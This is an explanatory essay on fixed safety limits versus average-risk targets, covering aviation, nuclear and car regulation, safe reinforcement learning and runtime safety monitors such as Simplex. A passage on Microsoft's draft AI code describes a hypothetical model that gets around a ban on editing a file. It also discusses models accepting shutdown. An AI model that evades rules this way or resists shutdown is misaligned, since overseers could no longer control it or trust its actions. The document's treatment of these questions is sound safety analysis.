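In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman doubts that the public will care much about averages of any kind. He predicts that after each serious crash, people will ask whether they would have avoided it themselves. Most drivers think they are better than average, so most will answer yes. His main example is the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, a mistake he thinks no reasonable human driver would have made.

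Surveys support part of this argument. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (*How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, 2021) found in three experiments with 4,566 participants that people would not adopt self-driving cars unless the cars were extremely safe, partly because they distrusted algorithms and overrated their own driving. An earlier survey by Liu, Yang and Xu, which Koopman and Widen cite, found that people would tolerate self-driving cars that were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would require a hundredfold improvement. Waymo's reported injury crash rate would put it just past the lower threshold.

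The same surveys also count against the stronger claim in Koopman's title. Respondents found the cars more acceptable when the accident rate was lower, so statistics did matter to them. But they were considering a hypothetical rate, while Koopman is predicting how people will react to news of a real victim. People may well care about the rate in a survey and still disregard it when they hear about a victim.

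Newer British research is also mixed. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops with drivers and non-drivers in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Participants described good driving in terms of behaviour and seldom mentioned casualty figures. When shown examples of road incidents, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them, much as Koopman would expect. Yet when asked what evidence would convince them that a car was safe, they put most trust in independent certification and data on real-world safety outcomes. Unlike people reading about a crash, they had also spent the session hearing from experts.

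Koopman and Widen often move between what the public will accept and what it ought to accept, which can differ. Most people believe they drive better than the median driver, but at most half of them can be right. If regulators demanded a hundredfold improvement because of that belief, others would die because of a mistake. But a pedestrian who objects to a doubled risk of being run over is not making that kind of mistake.

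## Why regulators keep fixed limits whatever the average

Koopman and Widen object to averages mainly because of who gets hurt. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants keep fixed limits for other reasons, most of which should appeal even to someone who cares only about the total number of deaths.

Regulators keep fixed limits partly because nobody knows the chance of a rare disaster very precisely. With the invented machine, a small error in estimating that chance could change the conclusion about whether automation saves lives or causes more deaths, and ten years of records might not be enough to detect the error. A designer may find it much easier to show that no single fault can set off the disaster, because she needs to know only what the parts are and what happens when each one breaks, not how often they break.

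Inspectors can also check a limit before anyone gets hurt. An engineer can disconnect one of an aircraft's two flight computers on the ground and see whether the other takes over, even on a prototype that has never carried a passenger.

Limits that require several independent barriers protect people from undetected mistakes in the safety analysis. Suppose an engineer calculates that a relief valve will stick once in a million times, but she has overlooked corrosion and it really sticks once in 10,000. If the valve is the only protection, the danger is 100 times what she thought. If a second barrier fails once in 100 times, both fail together once in a million times (1/10,000 × 1/100), so the plant is as safe as she believed. The second barrier would not make up for her error if the corrosion attacked it too.

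A breach of a limit is usually easy to prove, and there is little to argue about if the recorder shows that a reactor exceeded its licensed pressure. Averages are easier to dispute. With self-driving cars, companies and their critics can argue for years about which human drivers to include in the baseline, and a company that wants a good average has a reason to pick the assumptions that produce one.

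Some losses are also permanent. The Soviet authorities evacuated about 49,000 people from Pripyat after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and the town is still empty. Later years without an accident have not reversed that loss. Engineers can learn from small accidents what to fix before a large one happens, but not if the first accident is the worst possible one.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. A clear rule is easy to enforce even when it serves no purpose, and a limit that keeps a safer machine out of service leads to deaths the machine would have prevented, as any other delay would. Two works of economic theory help to show when a limit is justified despite those deaths.

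### When a limit beats a trade-off

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compares rules, such as a 55 mph speed limit, with standards, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Lawmakers need to do more work to write a rule, because they must study many situations in advance, but the rule then takes less work to apply. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often.

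Suppose a detailed rule costs $10 million to write and $1,000 to apply to each case, while a vague standard costs $1 million to write and $100,000 to argue over in each case. The rule becomes cheaper overall at about 91 cases. Reactor operators need to know every second whether the pressure is acceptable, so working out a numerical limit is worth the expense. Engineers can also build that limit into a controller, but not an instruction to keep the pressure reasonable. But a robotaxi that meets a marching band or a flooded underpass may be in a situation that no rule writer has studied, and a standard such as "careful and competent" driving works better there.

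The economist Martin Weitzman studied a different choice in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator who does not know a firm's costs can put a price on harm and let the firm decide how much to cause, or can fix the amount. For example, a tank might burst at 1,400 pounds per square inch (psi) and mostly hurt the neighbours. The regulator charges the owner $1,000 a day for every psi above 1,325, expecting this to keep the pressure down. If a new contract makes each extra psi worth $2,000 a day, the owner profits by paying the charge and raising the pressure, so a fixed limit would have protected the neighbours much better.

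Now suppose the harm is soot from a chimney, and each extra kilogram does about the same damage. A firm that finds soot unexpectedly expensive to remove can pay the charge and emit more. That is better than a limit that forces it to spend $10 to prevent $1 of damage.

Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a limit can be written as

advantage = σ² × (c − d) ÷ 2c².

Here σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the firm's costs, c is how quickly each further unit of safety becomes more expensive, and d is how quickly the benefit of each further unit falls. If σ² is 8 and c is 2, the price's advantage over the limit is 2 − d. The price does better by 1 if d is 1, as for the soot, and the limit does better by 3 if d is 5. The formula assumes that costs and benefits change smoothly, so for a tank that suddenly bursts it shows only whether the price or the limit does better,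 not by how much.

In Weitzman's model, uncertainty about the size of the harm affects limits and prices equally, unless it is correlated with uncertainty about costs. So not knowing whether an accident would kill 50 people or 5,000 is not, on its own, a reason for a regulator to prefer a limit. The case for a limit is strong when harm grows fast beyond some threshold. Ignorance is a better argument for a limit that engineers can check without estimating any probabilities, and aviation has a well-known example of one.

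### No single failure may destroy an aircraft

US rule 25.1309 governs the safety of systems on large aircraft, including the software and electronics that fly them. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised the rule in August 2024, defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", and the rule also requires that no single failure can cause one.

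The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which explains how manufacturers can comply, puts "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion per flight hour, the figure British authorities worked out in the 1970s. The limits are looser for less serious failures. The limit is about one in ten million per flight hour for a failure that could seriously injure or kill a small number of passengers, and about one in 100,000 for one that significantly increases the crew's workload.

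A manufacturer must meet both conditions. If a valve fails once in ten billion hours, and its failure would bring down the aircraft, the design passes the numerical test by a factor of ten but still breaks the rule against catastrophic single failures. Designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is. The FAA also treats a set of failures as one failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. If two flight computers share a power cable, the loss of both therefore counts as a single failure, because one break in the cable disables both.

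In its guidance, the FAA warns that calculations of very small failure probabilities are too variable and uncertain to be sufficient on their own in most cases, and that a result of one in a billion does not count if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA makes an exception for failures so implausible that "any knowledgeable, experienced person" would rule them out, but manufacturers may not use a probability calculation to claim it.

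Even this important ban applies only where engineers know how to meet it, so it does not cover failures where no backup part could take over. A turbine disc that breaks up can throw fragments through the fuselage, and an engine cannot carry a spare disc. Rule 25.1309 leaves such failures to other regulations, which require designers to minimise the danger.

The ban on single failures that could cause a catastrophe was missing from the FAA's general rule for more than half a century. The agency said in its 2022 proposal that it had written the ban into rule 25.1309 in 1965 and removed it by mistake in 1970. Separate bans covered flight controls from 1970 and engine installations from 1977, and the agency kept recommending the same approach for everything else. Airliners became far safer over those decades, so their record owes at least as much to designers' habits as to the rule's exact wording.

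### Faults that nobody can see

A backup part adds little safety if one of the pair has already failed and nobody knows. In May 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with a contaminated valve in the controls of a thrust reverser, a device that turns engine thrust forward to slow an aircraft after landing. In flight, a short circuit combined with the contamination to deploy the reverser, and the aircraft crashed, killing 223 people. The contamination was a latent failure, a fault that stays hidden until a second fault or an unusual demand exposes it.

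The FAA (2006) asked an advisory group of manufacturers and regulators to work out how to handle the specific risk that hidden faults create. Specific risk is the risk on a particular flight, given the aircraft's actual condition, rather than the average risk across all flights. Among other things, the group had to consider whether it is ever acceptable for a hidden fault to leave an aircraft one failure away from catastrophe.

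Suppose a hidden fault is present on one flight in a million. On those flights, a second fault that would bring down the aircraft has a one in a thousand chance of occurring each hour. The average chance of a crash from this combination is

1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

The average risk meets the target of one in a billion per hour. But people on the affected flight face a risk of one in a thousand per hour, a million times the average. On a ten-hour flight, they have about a 1% chance of dying. No airline would let the aircraft take off if it knew about the fault.

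The 2024 amendment requires manufacturers to eliminate hidden faults that could contribute to a serious accident where practical. Where it is not, they must keep the time that a fault can stay hidden as short as possible. They need not do either if the system would still meet the normal targets with the hidden fault already present.

Stricter conditions apply where two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. According to the FAA, the manufacturer must then show all of the following:

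- It would be impractical to add further protection, such as a warning device or a third component.
- Once any one hidden fault is present, the chance of the catastrophe is no more than about one in 100,000 per flight hour.
- The hidden faults that could combine with any given second fault have a total probability of no more than one in a thousand.

The design in the example easily meets the last condition, since its hidden fault is present on only one flight in a million. But the chance of a crash on a flight with the fault is 100 times what the rule allows, so the manufacturer would have to change the design.

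An example design in the FAA guidance fails for the opposite reason. One component breaks, with no sign that it has broken, four times in a million hours. Mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it has broken by the time of the check is 0.004. A second fault is so rare that both would occur together on only about one 2.5-hour flight in a billion, which meets the average target. But 0.004 is four times the limit for a hidden fault. Checking the component every 250 hours would reduce the probability to 0.001, and the design would pass.

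Someone who judges safety by the average might think this extra work is wasted. Passengers do not know which flight has the hidden fault, so before takeoff they all face the same tiny risk. Two designs with the same average will also kill the same number of people over time. On this view, the FAA has no reason to care how the risk divides between the first fault and the second.

The best answer concerns mistakes in the estimates. Compare the original design with one whose hidden fault is 100 times more common, but whose second fault is 100 times rarer:

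| | Original design | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault present | 1 flight in 1,000,000 | 1 flight in 10,000 |
| Second fault, per hour | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average risk of a crash, per hour | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |
| Average risk if the hidden fault is really present on 1 flight in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |

Both designs have the same estimated risk, but only the alternative meets the new rule. If mechanics miss the hidden fault more often than the manufacturer expected, the original design becomes 1,000 times as dangerous as it should be, and the alternative only ten times. People are especially likely to undercount hidden faults. The limits on specific risk should therefore also reduce the average number of deaths, unless the estimates are much better than they usually are.

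The limits came from a good deal of bargaining. The advisory group's 2010 report included seven dissenting opinions on latent failures. The group chose one in 100,000 partly because typical aircraft parts already achieved it, and a stricter limit might have forced manufacturers to redesign systems with acceptable records. In 2022 the FAA proposed applying the one-in-a-thousand limit, where practical, to every hidden fault that could contribute to a serious accident. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would cover even combinations of four or five failures, and the FAA moved the wider limit into its guidance.

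Frequent inspections can also do harm. The FAA accepts that some checks would require mechanics to take apart complicated equipment between flights, when they are more likely to reassemble it incorrectly. In those cases it allows a longer interval so that mechanics can do the work in a maintenance facility. European authorities adopted similar limits in January 2020, and American manufacturers already had to meet them to sell aircraft in Europe, so the FAA expects the change to cost them little.

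### Reactors and the rule that the NRC relaxed

In a common type of Westinghouse reactor, the cooling water normally stays at about 2,235 psi above atmospheric pressure. An automatic trip shuts down the reactor at about 2,385 psi, and the safety limit is 2,735 psi. The 350 psi between the trip and the limit allows for gauge errors and for the seconds the control rods take to drop into the core, during which the pressure may keep rising.

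Unnecessary trips are expensive. A 1,000-megawatt plant that sells electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour loses $1.2 million for each day it stands idle. Many plants therefore use four separate sets of sensors and trip the reactor when any two detect a problem. One faulty sensor can't shut down the plant by itself, and if it misses a real problem, the other three can still trigger a shutdown.

The traditional single-failure criterion in nuclear regulation applies the same thinking to other safety equipment. Designers start with an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, and assume that one component of the emergency equipment also fails. They must show that the remaining equipment can still handle the accident. If cooling the core takes one emergency pump, the plant needs at least two. This differs from the aviation rule, which requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe.

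The single-failure criterion is simple to check but crude. It treats a valve that sticks once in 50 attempts the same as one that sticks once in 50,000. It also does not require designers to protect the plant against two independent failures, even if both are fairly common. A plant can satisfy the criterion and still have an accident like the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, when a relief valve stuck open and the operators, misled by their instruments, reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. About half the core melted.

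In March 2026, the NRC created a rule, known as Part 53, that lets companies choose an alternative route to a licence (NRC, 2026). Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reported that officials expect this route to be faster and cheaper, with reviews taking 18 months or less and application costs falling by as much as half.

The NRC's Part 53 rule does not require the single-failure criterion. *Part 53*, the agency's overview of the rule, explains that the criterion ignored how much each component matters to the plant's safety. Applicants must instead evaluate the whole plant's risks, provide several layers of protection and monitor how well equipment performs.

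The rule also makes more room for automation. Under the older rules, a licensed operator must be at the controls whenever a reactor is running. Part 53 allows smaller staffs and remote operation. It also lets a plant change its output automatically in response to outside signals, such as rising demand for electricity, if appropriate safeguards are in place.

Plants that can deal with accidents without human help may use "generally licensed" operators, who do not need to apply to the NRC individually for a licence. Under the eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026), the agency decides whether a plant qualifies when it approves the plant's operating licence. The law firm Pillsbury says these operators qualify on a type of reactor. In *Part 53*, the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, welcomes the change because staffing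 rules written for large plants can become a major cost for small ones.

The NRC still requires plants to meet set safety criteria and stay within the operating limits in their licences, and designers to analyse a fixed set of assumed accidents. The eCFR's *Part 53* (2026) also defines "defense in depth" as at least two independent layers of protection, so that the plant never depends entirely on one layer, "no matter how robust". This is close to a single-failure rule for whole layers of protection. Designers may now rely on a single pump if it is very reliable, but they still need more than one barrier between the fuel and the public, however reliable each barrier is.

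Within two years, American regulators restored a ban on single failures to the general rule for aircraft and dropped a related rule, the single-failure criterion, for some reactors. The NRC has a reasonable case. Some new reactors can cool themselves for days without pumps, so a second pump would add cost and maintenance without making anyone safer. But the criterion requires no estimate of probabilities, which makes it most useful for designs with little operating history, and companies are likely to choose Part 53 for those designs.

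An error would do less damage at a small, remote plant, but Part 53 covers reactors of any size, and the NRC may allow them within towns of more than 25,000 people after weighing the risks to society against the benefits. Fixed limits usually prevent this kind of trade-off. It depends heavily on estimates of severe accidents that, for a new type of reactor, nobody has yet been able to compare with experience.

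### Defects and brake pedals

American car regulation sets a looser hard limit. Federal law requires a manufacturer to recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if the model's overall crash rate is low. In a 1975 case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if more than a trivial number fail in normal use. Two years later, the same court ruled against General Motors over carburettors that could set engines on fire, although the company argued that few people would be hurt.

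A fault can meet this test without visibly changing the safety average. If one bug in Waymo's software caused an injury crash every 100 million miles, it would raise the company's injury crash rate only from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles. Regulators could still demand a recall, as they could over the school buses.

Recalls seldom force a choice between the limit and the average. Most owners keep driving while they wait for a repair, and a robotaxi company can often correct its software across the fleet within days. Even someone who cares only about total deaths would want the bug fixed. The limit and the average conflict when a regulator takes safer-than-human cars off the road until the company fixes the problem, as California did on its freeways. The word "unreasonable" in the recall law also leaves room for judgement, which makes the law a standard in Kaplow's terms, though one that applies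 to each defect separately.

Detailed federal standards for new vehicles apply alongside the recall law, and many were written for vehicles with a human driver. The standard for car brakes, for instance, requires a foot control and requires the car to stop from 100 kilometres per hour within 70 metres in a basic test. A foot pedal is of little use in a car with no driver's seat, but the stopping distance matters just as much.

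The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which writes these standards, announced in September 2025 that it would revise those on gear selectors, windscreen wipers and lights for cars without manual controls. In 2026 it plans to remove other requirements written for human drivers, such as the one for a brake pedal, and to develop performance standards for automated driving. Companies have needed exemptions to sell cars without the required controls, and federal law has long capped exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer.

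Regulators could stop requiring a brake pedal without weakening the limit on stopping distance. But passengers or firefighters might then lose a way to stop a car that is behaving dangerously, so regulators might reasonably require an emergency stop button instead.

A performance standard for driving itself will be much harder to write. An inspector can measure 70 metres with a tape, but no single measurement shows whether a car will handle an unfamiliar construction site correctly. If regulators publish a fixed set of tests, manufacturers may design their software to pass those tests and neglect everything else. If regulators use a vague standard, manufacturers will not know in advance what they have to do. Kaplow's theory suggests starting with a fairly general standard and adding precise rules for situations that turn out to be common, such as stopped school buses.

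### Decisions that only people may make

Some limits bar automation from making a decision at all, however good its record. Airlines must carry two pilots, for example, even though an autopilot does most of the flying. The best-known case is the use of nuclear weapons. The United States committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end their use. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

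In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that a real attack would involve so few, and he reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches. Because a person reviewed the warning, the Soviet Union had a chance to correct an error that would have been irreversible if a machine had launched the response. This one success does not prove that people are more reliable than machines, since another officer might have believed the warning.

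In 2019 the American defence writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin challenged this limit, arguing that faster missiles could leave a president too little time to respond and that the United States should therefore consider an automated system for retaliation. Human control might make war more likely if an enemy believed that a quick strike could prevent any response. The argument is weaker for a country with nuclear submarines at sea, because they would probably survive an attack and could respond hours or days later. Such a country loses little by waiting for a person to decide, whereas a mistaken launch could kill millions.

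It makes sense to reserve a decision for people when a mistake would be irreversible and a delay would do little harm. A car's emergency braking doesn't meet the second condition. At 60 mph a car travels about 27 metres every second, so a system that waited two seconds for a person's approval would often hit whatever it had detected. An unnecessary stop can also cause a crash, but usually a much less serious one.

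Microsoft has proposed a broader restriction for general-purpose AI. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above a model's capabilities, independence and task completion, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The company's models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules.

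These are hard limits because finishing a thousand useful tasks would not excuse a model for resisting one shutdown. Accepting a shutdown usually does little harm, since most office work can wait, though it could be dangerous if the model were running a hospital ventilator. Compliance with the other requirement is harder to check than a reactor's pressure. If a programmer tells a model not to edit a file and the model writes a second program that edits it, the model has clearly got around the rule. If the model copies the file and edits the copy, people may disagree about whether it has done so. Microsoft had not yet used the draft to train its models when it published the code, and it plans to use a revised version from 2027.

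## Putting a learned controller inside fixed limits

Many control engineers think a machine can aim for good average performance and still stay within fixed limits if a separate, simpler system enforces them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) presents this as a way around the usual trade-off between performance and safety.

The approach is most attractive for learned controllers, because nobody wrote down the rules they follow. Many of them come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually changes its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. A cooling program rewarded only for saving electricity might learn to let the equipment overheat. Engineers therefore add a safety requirement, which can be either a hard limit or another average, depending on how it is worded.

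### Four ways to write a safety requirement

Suppose the cooling program works in runs of one day, and each minute above a set temperature has a cost of 1. Write C for the total cost of a run. An engineer could choose any of these requirements:

| Requirement | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Cap on the expected cost | E[C] ≤ b |
| Cap on the probability of a violation | P(C > 0) ≤ p |
| Cap on the mean of the worst cases | mean of C over the worst α% of runs ≤ m |
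| Condition at every step | temperature ≤ limit, in every minute of every run |

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists a cap on expected cost among the most popular constraints. It suits learning programs because costs add up over a run as rewards do. The program can maximise reward − λC, where λ is the weight on each unit of cost C, and training adjusts λ until the average cost is within the limit b. This controls the total, but the program can still incur costs wherever that earns the most reward.

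Suppose the budget is 0.05. In 1,000 runs that are typical of its long-term behaviour, the program has no cost in 999 and a cost of 10 in the other. Its average cost is 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.01, which is within the budget, and it could have five such runs per 1,000 without exceeding the budget. But in that one run the equipment spent ten minutes above the temperature limit, so the program fails the condition that the temperature stay within the limit at every step.

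The other two caps catch different faults. Compare this program with one that exceeds the temperature for a single minute in ten of its 1,000 runs:

| | One run with a cost of 10 | Ten runs with a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability of a violation | 0.1% | 1% |
| Mean cost of the worst five runs | 2 | 1 |
| Condition at every step | broken | broken |

Only the first program meets a 0.5% cap on the probability of a violation, and only the second meets a cap of 1.5 on the mean of the worst five runs. The cap on probability makes more sense for a vaccine store if any warm spell spoils the stock. The cap on the worst runs is better for computers that can stand a minute of heat but not ten.

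Statisticians call the mean of the worst cases conditional value at risk. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests using it for medical treatment, to control rare but severe side effects, and for robots that might collide with things. The result depends heavily on what share of cases counts as the worst. The hypothetical machine introduced at the start kills 20 people in an ordinary year and 5,020 in the 1% of years with a large event. The mean over the worst 1% of years is 5,020 deaths, but over the worst 5% it is (5,020 + 4 × 20) ÷ 5 = 1,020. A regulator with a cap of 2,000 deaths would therefore reject the machine if it used the worst 1% of years but accept it if it used the worst 5%.

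*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows, in work on humanoid and flying robots, that a cap on the average penalty can also enforce a cap on probability. Suppose a run has 100 steps and the engineer wants at most a 1% chance of any unsafe step. She gives each unsafe step a penalty of 0.9999 and each safe step a credit of 0.0001. If penalties minus credits average zero or less per run, the program averages at most 0.01 unsafe steps per run, so at most 1% of runs can contain one.

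The reverse does not hold. A program that spends 20 steps in danger in one run out of 1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of a violation, but it averages 0.02 unsafe steps per run and breaks the cost cap. The conversion is therefore stricter than necessary. It also works as stated only if late costs count as much as early ones. Many learning methods discount later costs, and with a discount of 1% per step, a violation at the end of a 100-step run counts little more than a third as much as one at the start.

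### A car 40 metres from a wall

A controller has to look ahead to meet a condition at every step. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but nothing can prevent the crash. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) similarly separates the states that satisfy the limits now from the smaller set in which the controller will keep satisfying them. The engineer has to keep the system inside the smaller set.

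For a car, school physics is enough to find that set. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a rate a takes v² ÷ 2a metres to stop. If the wall is d metres away, the highest permitted speed is

v = √(2 × a × d).

A car with 40 metres left that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop in time from a speed of at most √(2 × 5 × 40) = √400 = 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph. At 21 metres per second it would need 44.1 metres, so braking could no longer stop it in time.

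Automated insulin pumps have a slower version of the same problem. Insulin goes on lowering blood sugar for hours after the pump delivers it, and the pump cannot remove it. A patient's blood sugar may be normal at three o'clock even though the insulin already in her body will make it dangerously low by four. The controller has to account for insulin that is still active and cut the dose before blood sugar gets too low. It also cannot leave the pump off for long, because a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without insulin.

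### How a safety monitor works

A safety monitor uses this kind of calculation to supervise a controller that nobody fully understands. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the best-known design, Simplex, to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues and a 2001 paper by Sha, who summed it up as using simplicity to control complexity. *Certified Control* (2021) describes Simplex as two controllers running side by side. The main one can use neural networks or other technology that is hard to verify. Engineers build the backup carefully from conservative technology and work out the states from which it can always recover.

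In a car approaching a wall, a monitor that makes ten checks a second would repeat these steps:

1. The main controller proposes a command, such as accelerating at 2 m/s².
2. The monitor calculates the position and speed that the car would have a tenth of a second later.
3. It checks whether the backup, full braking, could still stop the car in time from there.
4. If so, the command goes through unchanged. If not, a switch hands control to the backup.

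Suppose the car is 43 metres from the wall and travelling at 20 metres per second. After a tenth of a second of acceleration, it would be 40.99 metres away at 20.2 metres per second. It could then stop in 40.8 metres, so the monitor allows the command. At the next check, the same command would leave the car 38.96 metres from the wall but needing 41.6 metres to stop, so the monitor rejects it and brakes. The car stops about 19 centimetres from the wall.

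The monitor doesn't have to analyze why the main controller issued a command to accelerate. A company can therefore retrain the main controller without repeating the proof that the car will stop. However, Hobbs and colleagues stress that a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

Aviation has a standard for such systems, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. ASTM wrote it mainly for drones, though it may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft. It adds a component that checks incoming data for consistency before the monitor uses them. The designer sets the bounds the aircraft must stay within, and any breach counts as a failure of the safety system, even if nobody is hurt. The monitor therefore has to act at a threshold inside those bounds, just as a reactor trips before its pressure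 reaches the safety limit.

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the parts that supervise the main controller must meet the level of assurance that the controller's job requires. The monitor, the switch and the backup must all meet the strictest level if a steering error could destroy the aircraft. The backup can perform worse than the main controller, but it must be safe everywhere the main controller operates. If the monitor or the backup would not work somewhere, the designer must improve it or rule out flying there. For example, a drone whose only backup is to land straight down might have to stay away from motorways.

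Choosing a fallback is easier for some machines than for others. A car can usually stop, but an aeroplane in flight cannot. Hobbs and colleagues note that an aeroplane can instead circle in a safe place, and a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit.

### An F-16 that pulled itself up

The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The fighter fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A safety monitor called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The US Air Force had begun installing the system less than two years earlier.

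The system continually predicts the path of this one recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a map of the terrain. It acts when the predicted path, plus a margin, would hit the ground. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system must not activate during landing or refuelling, or when equipment it relies on has failed, and the pilot can switch it off.

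That order reflects how pilots might react to false alarms. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that the system would not annoy pilots if it waited until less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a recovery and still avoid the ground.

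False alarms are hard to avoid in any monitor that checks frequently. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. Even if only one check in a million raised a false alarm, the monitor would interrupt the pilot about once every 28 hours of flying.

### A gentler limit

Switching straight to full braking may be safe, but passengers would not enjoy it. A control barrier function lets a monitor intervene gradually. It is a formula whose value, h, is zero or more in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. For the car,

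h = 2ad − v².

At 20 metres per second and 40 metres from the wall, h is zero. The monitor lets h fall by no more than k × h per second, where the engineer chooses k. Far from the wall, h is large and the monitor barely restricts the car. As h approaches zero, its maximum rate of fall does too, so h never becomes negative.

If the car accelerates at a rate u, h falls by 2v(a + u) per second. The monitor therefore requires

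u ≤ (k × h ÷ 2v) − a.

With k set to 1 and a speed of 20 metres per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 80 metres | 400 | 5 m/s² |
| 60 metres | 200 | 0 |
| 50 metres | 100 | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 40 metres | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

The monitor chooses the permitted command closest to the one the main controller proposed. If the controller proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² when the car is 60 metres away, the car holds its speed instead. If k were 2, the car could still hold its speed at 50 metres but would have to brake more sharply afterwards.

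Finding a suitable formula is much harder for a complicated machine. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the usual methods scale poorly and may find a safe set much smaller than the true one, which would restrict the machine unnecessarily. Engineers can instead have the monitor simulate the backup while the machine runs, as the F-16 system does. That works for more complicated machines, but small errors affect the prediction more as the simulated recovery gets longer.

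### Cooling Google's data centres

Google has put a learned controller inside limits of this kind to cool its data centres. In 2016 Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind built a system that recommended settings to human operators, who found that applying them took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controlled the cooling directly.

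Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different actions would affect energy use, and the system picks the actions that should use the least energy while satisfying its safety constraints. It discards actions with low-confidence predictions. The software checks the chosen actions against limits set by the operators, and then the building's control equipment checks them against its own limits. If the learned system breaks a constraint, control automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also return to conventional rules at any time.

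Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its earlier level when the system started and about 30% below after nine months. By then the system had over 80 million training examples, up from roughly 12 million. It had learned, for instance, to use winter weather to produce colder water. The company had restricted the system to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

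These figures are Google's own, and they measure energy use rather than safety. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the safeguards intervened or how many bad actions they stopped. The results still show that a learned controller can improve a good deal while staying within fixed limits. Cooling is also a fairly easy case because temperatures usually change slowly enough for a check every five minutes, the conventional controls are a proven backup, and a mistake is more likely to damage computers than people.

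### Teaching the controller to obey

A monitor that constantly overrides the controller would make the machine slow and jerky. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train controllers that rarely come near the limit, and several recent papers replace the budget for average cost with a condition that must hold at every step.

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) starts from the observation that when a learning method does not build a model of the system, it can be hard to make the controller very safe without making it perform much worse. The paper's method changes the controller in small updates, each of which must achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible reduction in cost. If an update could cut the cost from 10 to 6 and the fraction is a half, the update has to cut the cost only to 8, which leaves more freedom to raise the reward.

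Wagner and colleagues prove that, in systems with a finite number of states, an idealised version of their method eventually reaches zero cost and the highest reward possible at that cost. The practical version is an approximation, which they report was very safe and effective on simulated robot tasks. But while the cost is still falling, say from 10 to 8, the controller is breaking the limit. That does no harm in a simulator, whereas a controller that learned this way on a real road would hit things while it was learning.

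Three papers from 2026 make meeting the safety condition at every step part of the learning problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the penalty on violations but uses a neural network to set it, so the penalty can be higher in more dangerous states. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, but a real car may brake well on one metre of tarmac and slide on the next. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) assumes that the controller can observe the complete state of the system, but a real car cannot see a child behind a parked van.

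These assumptions make the mathematics manageable, but a proof about the learned controller may not hold on the road. For now, such training is more useful for reducing how often the monitor has to step in than for replacing it.

### What the safety standards say about AI

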